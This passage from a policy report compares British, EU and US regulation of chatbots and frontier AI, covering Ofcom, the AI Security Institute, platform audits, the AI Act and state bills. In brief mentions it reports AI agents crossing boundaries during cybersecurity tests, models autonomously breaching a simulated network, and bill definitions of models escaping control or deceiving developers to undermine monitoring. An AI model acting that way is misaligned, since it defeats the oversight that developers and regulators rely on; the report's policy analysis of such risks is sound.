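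Ofcom could investigate Novi, the company behind an AI service called Joi.com, on different grounds. It announced that investigation on 15 January as part of a wider programme on adult sites. Ofcom was examining whether Novi had assessed if children were likely to use the service and whether it had effective age checks to keep them from pornography. If Novi had done both, it would have met the duties under investigation, whatever else its chatbot told people.

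However, Parliament wrote the Act for material that one person posts and others come across. It requires a platform to minimise the time illegal content stays up and to remove it swiftly after learning about it. A chatbot writes its answer only when somebody asks, and often only one person sees it. Deleting the answer achieves little, because the model can write another version a minute later. A regulator needs to know how often a model produces illegal content and how hard a user must try to get it.

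### The new power over chatbots

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to close this gap by regulations, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Online Safety*. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers could extend the Online Safety Act to AI services it misses and give them duties similar to the existing ones on illegal content. They could also give Ofcom matching powers to demand information, write a code and enforce it. Foreign services would be covered if people in Britain could use them and they posed a material risk of significant harm.

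The government accepted that it could not simply apply the old duties, because chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks. It wanted to consult before settling the details, but did not want to wait for another suitable bill. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. In June, Ofcom (2026) said in its AI strategy that it was preparing to help the government write them.

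According to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the House of Lords voted in March for a tougher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government favoured extending the Online Safety Act instead. Another law firm, Wiggin, lists an offence of this kind in the final Act alongside the new power.

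The amendment let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. In Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, one critic objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers. The government responds that ministers may use the power only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in the Act.

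The second purpose could cover some of the risks from frontier AI. The list includes terrorism offences, and British terrorism law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Regulations could therefore probably require a developer to assess whether its chatbot would help a terrorist build one, and to address that risk, without a new Act. This is a more direct route from chatbot safety to catastrophic risk than the Australian clause on instructions for crime, because the British government has said it wants to use the power for AI services specifically.

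Like the Australian law, the Act would probably not cover loss of control or models used only inside a laboratory. Ofcom also says the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, so the Act would probably not cover a person running a downloaded model on a home computer either.

### Whether the rules change what companies do

Britain's age-appropriate design code provides better evidence of results than the Online Safety Act because companies have had longer to respond to it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces the code. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) compares two studies of how companies responded, both by Steve Wood for a research centre at the London School of Economics.

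Wood's first study counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat announced between 2017 and 2024. Forty-two came in 2021, the year the code took effect. About half of the 128 altered a default, for example by making children's accounts private or switching off location tracking. The timing is good evidence that the code influenced these companies, but the count does not measure how much each change mattered.

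The follow-up, published in 2026, found 108 changes across 70 platforms over two years. This time Wood also asked whether children were safer. The total can't be compared with the earlier one, because Wood looked at far more companies over a much shorter time, but the results for the original four companies can. At those four, the largest group of changes was now tools for users, especially parental controls. These work only if a parent finds them and switches them on, whereas a private account protects a child even if the parents do nothing.

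Age checks raised similar doubts. Of the 70 platforms, 46 had at least one method of checking age, and many cited the Online Safety Act as their reason. But the charity Internet Matters found that almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get around, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents said they had let their child bypass one.

Posos Devrani blames the rule that a company meets its duty by following Ofcom's codes, because companies then put their effort into whatever is easiest to document. The risk would be greater with frontier models, where a company could follow a published list of safeguards and still release something dangerous that the list did not anticipate. Child-safety researchers can survey users to learn whether safeguards are working, but it would be too dangerous to test a safeguard against bioweapons by waiting to see whether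 it fails.

Wood's recommendations would bring child-safety law much closer to what Amodei wants for frontier AI. Wood would end the codes' protected status, require Ofcom to approve risk assessments before high-risk features reach children, and have independent bodies test and certify products. If Parliament agreed, Ofcom would for the first time hold back a product until it had seen evidence of safety. But the code has not been updated to address AI systems, and Wood found it unclear why AI companies had made their recent safety changes, though American lawsuits over children's suicides may have been one cause.

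The ICO's work on AI extends beyond the children's code. Its investigation of X and xAI covers the development of Grok as well as its use, because developers may process personal data when they build a model. ITPro's *Reports* says the ICO was also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after cybersecurity incidents. The ICO's power to do this comes from general data protection law rather than the code, and it allows the ICO to examine models at an earlier stage than Ofcom can.

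### Ofcom beside the AI Security Institute

| | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | Binding information requests, fines, applications for court orders | None; developers take part voluntarily |
| Access to models | The public product, and documents that Ofcom demands | Models before release, where the developer agrees |
| Technical work | Tests of Grok on X; experiments on removing watermarks from AI images | Tests of hacking ability; research on AI-made abuse images |
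| Money | Fees from regulated companies | Public funds |
| Power to stop a release | None; a court can restrict a service that is already breaking the rules | None |

AISI's most recent work shows how specialised its testing has become. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The network had no deliberate weak point, so they had to do original security research to get in. The newer model's runs cost a median of $168. Some of the test conditions made the attack easier. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

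Ofcom's researchers did not need network security expertise to judge Grok's pictures. Ofcom's technical staff have tested how easily someone can remove a watermark from an AI image, but that is quite different from measuring what a model can do to a hardened network.

The two bodies have already worked together on a frontier model. After Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in 2026 caused widespread concern about its hacking ability, Ofcom coordinated with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief companies on what such models meant for their security. AISI had assessed the model, and Ofcom had the contacts and the authority. Ofcom also wrote to communications providers, but it acted as the regulator of telephone and internet networks, under network-security laws unrelated to child safety. A bill before Parliament in June would also give it responsibilities for data centres, which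 might eventually help protect model weights from theft.

A regulator with several jobs, such as Ofcom, can be useful even when its child-safety powers do not fit frontier AI. Ofcom can pass on a warning to thousands of companies it already deals with, but it cannot make a developer give AISI a model. In its strategy, Ofcom describes a "bias against intervention" and says that companies may use AI without seeking its approval, which suggests it has little interest in becoming a licensing body.

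In August 2026, after AISI had documented AI agents crossing boundaries during cybersecurity tests, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary testing system but declined to rule out a law requiring testing, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a law could draw on Ofcom's rules for information requests and fines while leaving the tests to AISI.

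### Permission to test for abuse images

British law makes it a crime to make or possess a child abuse image, even if AI generated it and no real child appears. This left developers unable to test their safeguards directly, because a test that got past them would produce an illegal image. Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk.

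The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. They can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, and testing can take place before a model's release. The first version covered only tools for making abuse images. Before the bill passed, the government widened it to include advice on grooming children and, in a small spillover beyond child safety, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults without their consent.

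In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI says it will work with the Home Office to consult experts and design the scheme's conditions. These have to prevent images from leaking, limit what testers do and protect the researchers who have to look at the results. AISI has also written a safety protocol with Thorn, an American child-protection organisation.

Testing whether an AI model can help make biological weapons would require similar rules. A successful test might produce a recipe too dangerous to keep on an ordinary laptop, and a regulator would want to know who had seen it. If an authorisation scheme worked for abuse images, officials could copy its forms, contracts and inspection routines.

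The scheme is a weaker precedent for access to models, because it permits tests without requiring them. An authorised charity still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Criminal law is also less of an obstacle to testing models on biology and hacking than on abuse images. AISI can attack a simulated network without breaking into anyone's computer, and it already tests models under voluntary agreements. Frontier testers mostly lack a right of access, and the scheme does not give them one. The scheme also depends on regulations, so the Act did not by itself authorise anyone to begin testing.

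Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a neighbouring provision to the testing scheme, goes further by making it an offence to make, possess or supply a program "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, whether or not anyone has used it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. It gives defences to Ofcom's staff and the intelligence services so that they can examine such programs. AISI has no such defence and might need a minister's authorisation.

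Legislators could copy this offence for models deliberately trained to design pathogens. But like Australia's power over nudify tools, it would not fit a general-purpose frontier model. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says the offence targets people who adapt models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. AISI also warns that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines.

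## The European Union: platform risk audits, data protection and the AI Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is a general law for online platforms and search engines. It covers child protection along with illegal goods, election interference and threats to public security. Legislators wrote the law for many risks, and the regulator made children a priority after it came into force, which is the opposite of the order Tegmark recommends.

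By the end of 2026 the DSA covered part of ChatGPT. A separate law, the AI Act, sets duties for developers of the most capable models. Italy's data protection authority was the first European regulator to act against a leading AI company, and it used neither law. In 2023 it forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks, partly because the chatbot had no age checks.

### The yearly cycle for the largest services

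The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and polices them itself. Each company must assess and then reduce the "systemic risks" that arise from its service's design, functioning or use (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public security, public health and minors.

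It repeats the assessment every year. It must also make one before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

The company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act, whereas in Britain it must do so only when the regulator asks. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the rules on independence. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous twelve months, and it may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It must also reach "reasonable assurance", which means confirming that a statement is correct. Under a weaker standard, it could report only that it had found nothing wrong.

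Companies publish the audit reports, and vetted academics can request unpublished data to study systemic risks. The largest services pay the Commission an annual fee for its supervision. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only a court can ban a service, and in essence only if the service refuses to remove illegal content.

A separate duty, in Article 28, applies to online platforms of almost any size that minors can use. They must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for children's privacy, safety and security. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty, described in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, platforms should rate their risk to minors as low, medium or high and should not rely on users to state their own age. They should also switch off location tracking, microphone and camera access, and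 AI features by default. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors and the Commission can measure a company against them.

### What the audits found

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. When the audits came out in late 2024, Tech Policy Press reported that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms.

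The share of negative findings depends heavily on whether one counts whole services or individual duties. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). But only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% in the first round. KPMG considers this steady improvement, though it audits some of the platforms and so has an interest in the system.

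Other results make it hard to treat an audit opinion as a measure of safety. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. The only fully positive report went to Stripchat, a pornography site. In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had breached the Act, and criticised them for relying on visitors to declare their own age. The auditor may have examined an earlier period, and the Commission could still change its findings, but anyone can open a website and see whether it only asks visitors to confirm their age.

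Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, attributes much of the weakness to how auditors define their task. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the wording of each duty and used Meta's definitions of vague terms where they existed, such as "within 72 hours" for "timely". Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether the client has followed its own reading of the law. EY also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, which create many of the risks the Act addresses.

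*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in audits of the DSA's ban on using profiles to target advertisements at people whom platforms know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors took this to mean users who had given an age under 18, which excluded children who had claimed to be adults. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had checked the company's method of identifying minors "with reasonable accuracy", but published no method or error rate. Both companies received positive conclusions. On other duties, TikTok's auditors admitted what they could not establish, and TikTok got a worse result.

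Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors run simulated accounts, including some that behave like children, and record what the algorithm shows them. Frontier AI testers already work in much the same way, but DSA auditors have mostly reviewed documents and sampled records.

The big firms also usually decline to give an opinion on a duty when the Commission is investigating the company over it, though scrutiny would be most useful there. In the first round, EY gave none on Facebook's protection of minors or its assessment of systemic risk. The firms argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert thinks they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows them to skip a duty for this reason.

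FTI Consulting, a smaller rival, did give opinions on duties under investigation when it audited X in 2024. It was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative opinions on how a company managed systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second audit. BDO followed the industry's practice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. FTI was not always strict either. Zornetta notes that the firm judged X compliant on researchers' access to public data, although the Commission had already issued preliminary charges on that point. But X's change of auditor exposes a weakness that frontier AI audits would share if developers chose and paid their own auditors. A laboratory that received a critical report on its biosecurity could look for a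 more lenient auditor the following year, unless the law let a regulator choose the auditor or limited the laboratory's right to change it.

More detailed standards seem to help. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), a 1 December review of the third round, reports that most companies compared their child protection with the Commission's guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor of frontier models would need equally definite standards, such as a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

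### Enforcement on minors

The Commission has put more effort into children's safety than into most other parts of the DSA. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes several cases. In one, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep under-13s off Facebook and Instagram, and called the company's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". In another, it opened proceedings against Snapchat over grooming and the recruitment of children into crime.

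The EU also demanded changes to the design of the products. On 10 July it told Meta to change interfaces it considered too addictive, according to The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026). Two weeks later it objected that TikTok had not kept children's accounts private from adults. In November it told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

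Most of the cases on minors have produced investigations or preliminary findings. The fines on X, Temu and AliExpress concerned other matters. X was fined for misleading verification badges and poor advertising records, and the two shopping sites for their handling of illegal products. Albert attributes the slow pace partly to the complexity of the law and partly to the expected reaction from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

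The €200 million fine on Temu is nevertheless a useful precedent for frontier AI. The Commission found that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and had not examined its own service. On 3 December 2026 it made similar use of Meta's risk assessments in a case about scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Officials who can tell a serious risk assessment from a generic one, and prove the difference in a legal case, could apply that skill fairly well to AI developers' safety reports, although they would still need scientists to check the biology in those reports.

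### ChatGPT under the platform law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this status, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to these duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

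The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT's designation extends an existing law, without a new vote, to a technology its drafters had not considered. But this took almost four years and was possible only because ChatGPT had acquired a web search function with enough users. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number at 159.1 million, which is only part of ChatGPT's European audience. A popular chatbot that did not search the web might avoid designation.

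It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. A user can chat with the model without searching the web, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". OpenAI must assess the risks of its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that these could include the chat function. They add that an assessment should examine the model's training and design in any case, because both affect what appears in search results.

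If that argument succeeds, OpenAI will have to assess whether ChatGPT endangers public security, and a Commission official could reasonably ask about help with weapons. The assessment must also cover effects on minors. However, the separate duty to protect children in Article 28 applies to online platforms, a different legal category from search engines, so ChatGPT's designation does not trigger it. This part of the law may therefore do more for public security than for the teenagers who use ChatGPT. Like Australia's duty of care, it would not cover a stolen or unreleased model.

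### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act became law in 2024. It covers many uses of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have extra duties for any such model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American state laws.

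Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how to meet these duties. Companies may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

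That chapter requires every signatory to study four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It also requires companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five.

| | Digital Services Act, largest services | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
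|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Main risks | Illegal content, rights, elections, public security, health, minors | Under the Code: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Company's own work | Yearly risk assessment and mitigation | Capability tests, risk assessment and mitigation |
| Outside check | Yearly audit by a firm the company pays | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; no yearly audit in the Act |
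| Security of model weights | No specific duty | Required |
| Incident reports | Suspected crimes that threaten life | Serious incidents involving the model |
| Enforcer | European Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both laws use much the same general method, in which a company looks for systemic risks, reduces them and shows the Commission what it has done. Both also use industry codes to specify what broad duties require. Europe's codes on hate speech and disinformation began as voluntary schemes in 2016 and 2018, and the Commission made them part of the DSA system in 2025, as Compact explains. The AI Act therefore looks like a partial copy of the DSA, but legislators copied the general rules on systemic risk, which would have existed without the rules on children.

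The AI Act's requirements for dangerous-capability tests, security of model weights and incident reports have no real equivalent in the platform cycle. Its duties can also start sooner, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a laboratory that kept a model entirely for its own use might avoid it.

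These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power over frontier models than Ofcom or Australia's eSafety Commissioner has. Developers still do not need permission before releasing a model.

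ChatGPT's designation may complicate this. Recital 118, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, covers models built into the largest platforms and search engines. A developer that manages risk under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Weight theft and loss of control seem to qualify as such risks. But a company could argue that its platform assessment was enough for risks of manipulation or to public security. If the Commission accepted this, a weak platform audit could become the main outside check on part of a frontier model's safety.

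### What the AI Office took from platform enforcement

The AI Office and the DSA enforcement teams belong to the same Commission department, which handles digital policy. The Commission built the office in 2024 around the directorate that already worked on AI, not the one that enforced the DSA, though individual officials may have moved between the two.

Its methods and contracts also suggest a separate origin. The Code's rules on capability tests resemble frontier developers' own safety policies far more than they resemble platform audits. In 2025 the office sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical help, with separate lots for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. It probably would not have needed to buy this expertise if the platform teams or their auditors could have provided it.

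The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is the most likely channel for sharing methods. The Commission opened this technical team in 2023 to support DSA enforcement. It is part of the Commission's research service, which has also studied how to classify general-purpose models. Sharing researchers would be a modest form of spillover, and they specialise in studying algorithms of all kinds rather than in protecting children.

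The AI Office has been the one to expand where the two jobs have begun to merge. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the office should supervise AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. That would bring frontier AI specialists into platform regulation, the reverse of what Tegmark expects.

### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against two chatbots while the AI Act was still a draft. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that Replika had no age checks and gave children unsuitable replies. On 30 March it issued a similar order against ChatGPT, four months after it launched.

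OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the Garante objected that nothing enforced it. The Garante also objected that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for using personal data to train its models and had not told people enough about this use. Ten days before the Garante acted, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access in late April, after adding clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a screen that asked users to confirm their age. The screen relied on self-declaration, which the Commission later rejected in its guidelines. Still, a national regulator had used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that had applied since 2018, to make a leading AI company change its product within a month.

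The fines took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, 2025). In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. Under the GDPR, one country's authority takes the lead on a company with an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment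 when the Garante began its investigation, but Ireland's authority later became the lead and continues to scrutinise the company, according to Gupta's *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

The annulment does not undo the changes OpenAI made in 2023, but it makes the case a poor precedent for punishing a foreign developer. The GDPR is also only partly suited to catastrophic risk. Like the British data protection law behind the Grok investigation, it covers how a model is trained. But it regulates personal data, and a model could learn to design a pathogen from scientific papers without misusing anyone's data.

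The DSA and the AI Act avoid the problem that defeated the Garante. The Commission enforces the duties of the largest services and general-purpose model developers across the EU, so a company cannot remove a case from the Commission's jurisdiction by opening an office in another member state.

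## American bills that joined child safety to catastrophic risk

The European Union has one law for platforms and another for frontier models, but in 2026 legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah tried to cover harm to children and catastrophic risk in a single bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. These bills come close to a direct test of Tegmark's idea. If child safety wins votes that also help pass frontier AI rules, combined bills should do better than bills on frontier AI alone.

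All four bills failed, but Connecticut passed a law that covers both child safety and catastrophic risk, and Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier AI alone. The White House explored a deal in which Congress would pass child-safety laws and override state AI laws in one package.

### What Utah's bill would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286 in January. He told a House committee the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide. Most members of the public who spoke supported the bill, including parents worried about what social media had done to children (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*).

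The bill was modeled on frontier AI law. Like California's 2025 law, it would have required leading developers to publish safety plans. Fiefia said his addition was a child protection plan, which other states did not require. The bill therefore extended frontier AI law to child safety, while Tegmark recommends the opposite order.

The text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), placed its main duties on a "large frontier developer". That meant a company that had trained a model with at least the usual 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, counting its affiliates. The bill also kept the usual figures for catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the harm had to come from a single incident and in one of three ways:

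- the model helped someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition left out information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

Under the bill, a chatbot posed a child-safety risk if it might treat even one minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The child-safety duty applied only to chatbots that had at least a million monthly users, were likely to be used by minors, and were run by a large frontier developer. A company that built a companion chatbot on somebody else's model would not have been covered, however many children used it. Tennessee's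 version avoided this problem with a separate duty for chatbot providers that earned at least $25 million a year.

### The two plans compared

All large frontier developers had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risk, and those that ran a covered chatbot also needed a child protection plan. Seven of the ten items in the public safety plan had a counterpart in the child protection plan.

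| Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|
| Use national and international standards and industry best practice | Same |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether a model has reached them | Assess the risks to children, with no thresholds |
| Apply safeguards based on the results | Same |
| Review the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | None |
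| Use outside parties to assess the risks and safeguards | Same |
| Revisit and update the plan | Same |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | None |
| Identify and respond to serious incidents | Same, for incidents involving children |
| Make sure that staff carry out the plan | Same |
| Manage risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | None |

A plan for protecting children has little need for two of the omitted rules, those on stolen model weights and those on models that only the company's engineers can use. Australian and British online safety law also lacks these rules.

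The missing review before release is stranger. A developer had to assess child safety and publish a summary before putting a new model into its chatbot, but the child plan did not have to explain how the results affected the decision to release. Fiefia had told the committee that OpenAI, to keep up with a competitor, rushed out the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. If he was right, the bill's child-safety half left out the item most relevant to his own example.

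In theory, a state that already had the child protection plan could have turned it into a frontier law by adding three more items, as well as thresholds and new definitions. Finding people to enforce it would have been harder. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put the continuing cost to the state at $208,000 a year, which might pay for one or two officials but not a team able to check a developer's work on pathogens.

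The rules on incidents also differed. A developer had 15 days to report any safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Critical incidents included theft of model weights, some losses of control, and a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer had to tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. This rule did not apply to incidents involving a single child. The developer also had to send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months.

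The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that would have been subject to it, whereas Australia's new maximum is 5% of global revenue. Whistleblower protection was stronger. A developer could not punish an employee who reported a danger to the state or through the company's own channels, and a court could order reinstatement and double back pay.

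Fiefia had already dropped a mandatory outside audit and a set of safety standards from the bill. He told the committee that it required no government approval and "doesn't touch development". The bill set no rules for how developers build a model, but its definition of catastrophic risk covered the development and storage of models as well as their release. It therefore applied to more of the work inside laboratories than his description suggested.

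### What happened in five states

The committee recommended HB 286 on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs intervened with *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which, in a single sentence, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The bill never got a final vote.

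UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* says the House set the bill aside a few days after the memo, but PRIA (2026), a legislation tracker, dates that step to 5 February, a week before the memo. If PRIA is right, the memo cannot have caused the first delay, though private pressure might have. Axios' *Scoop*, published shortly after the memo, reported that White House officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill. Axios' source said the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

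Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed Tennessee's bill and that legislators had incorporated its comments. The amendments limited the bill to larger companies and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, but it is unclear which changes the White House requested, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

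The Tennessee House passed its version by 94 votes to none on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). By then the Senate had sent its own version back to committee, where it died. It is unclear how much of the frontier half remained in the Senate bill. StateScoop still described plans for catastrophic risk, but Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency* (2026), an AI-written summary of a hearing, says a Senate committee had cut the bill to child safety. If that is right, the Senate bill failed even without its frontier half.

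Illinois's combined bill, *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have required safety plans and outside audits, but it did not pass the Senate. Legislators instead handled the two subjects in separate bills. SB 315, on frontier models, passed both chambers with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, while SB 316, on chatbots and children, passed only the Senate.

The table uses Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker that the consumer group last updated on 23 June 2026.

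| State and controlling party | Bill covering both subjects | Separate bill on chatbots and children |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, Republican | HB 286 failed | HB 438 failed |
| Tennessee, Republican | HB 1898 passed the House, then failed | Two became law |
| Nebraska, officially nonpartisan with a Republican majority | LB 1083 failed | LB 525 became law |
| Illinois, Democratic | SB 3261 and its House twin failed | SB 316 passed the Senate, then failed |
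| Connecticut, Democratic | SB 5 became law | SB 86 failed |

Connecticut's SB 5 is a partial counterexample. It covers companion chatbots, automated employment decisions, and frontier models. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, describe its main frontier rule as a requirement for a system that lets employees report dangers anonymously, and mention nothing like Utah's safety plans. The law followed three years of debate and a threatened veto of an earlier bill in 2024, so it was a broad compromise on AI rather than a child-safety bill with frontier rules attached.

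### Why the joined bills failed

One of the five bills that covered both subjects became law, which is close to the success rate for other chatbot bills. Public Citizen's tracker shows 47 of those other bills that failed in 2026 and 10 that became law, a success rate of about 18%. The comparison is rough, because some of the failed bills were rival versions of one that passed, but it gives no reason to think that joining the subjects doomed the bills or helped them much.

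Technology companies' lobbyists objected to combining the two subjects in one bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet, an industry group, told Utah's committee that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. CCIA (2026), another trade association, made a similar argument in Tennessee. It argued that companies usually build parental controls and age settings into a product, so rules aimed at the underlying model could make that model harder to adapt for children. This is a fair description of parental controls, but Utah's bill asked developers to assess the risks and publish what they were doing, not to redesign their models.

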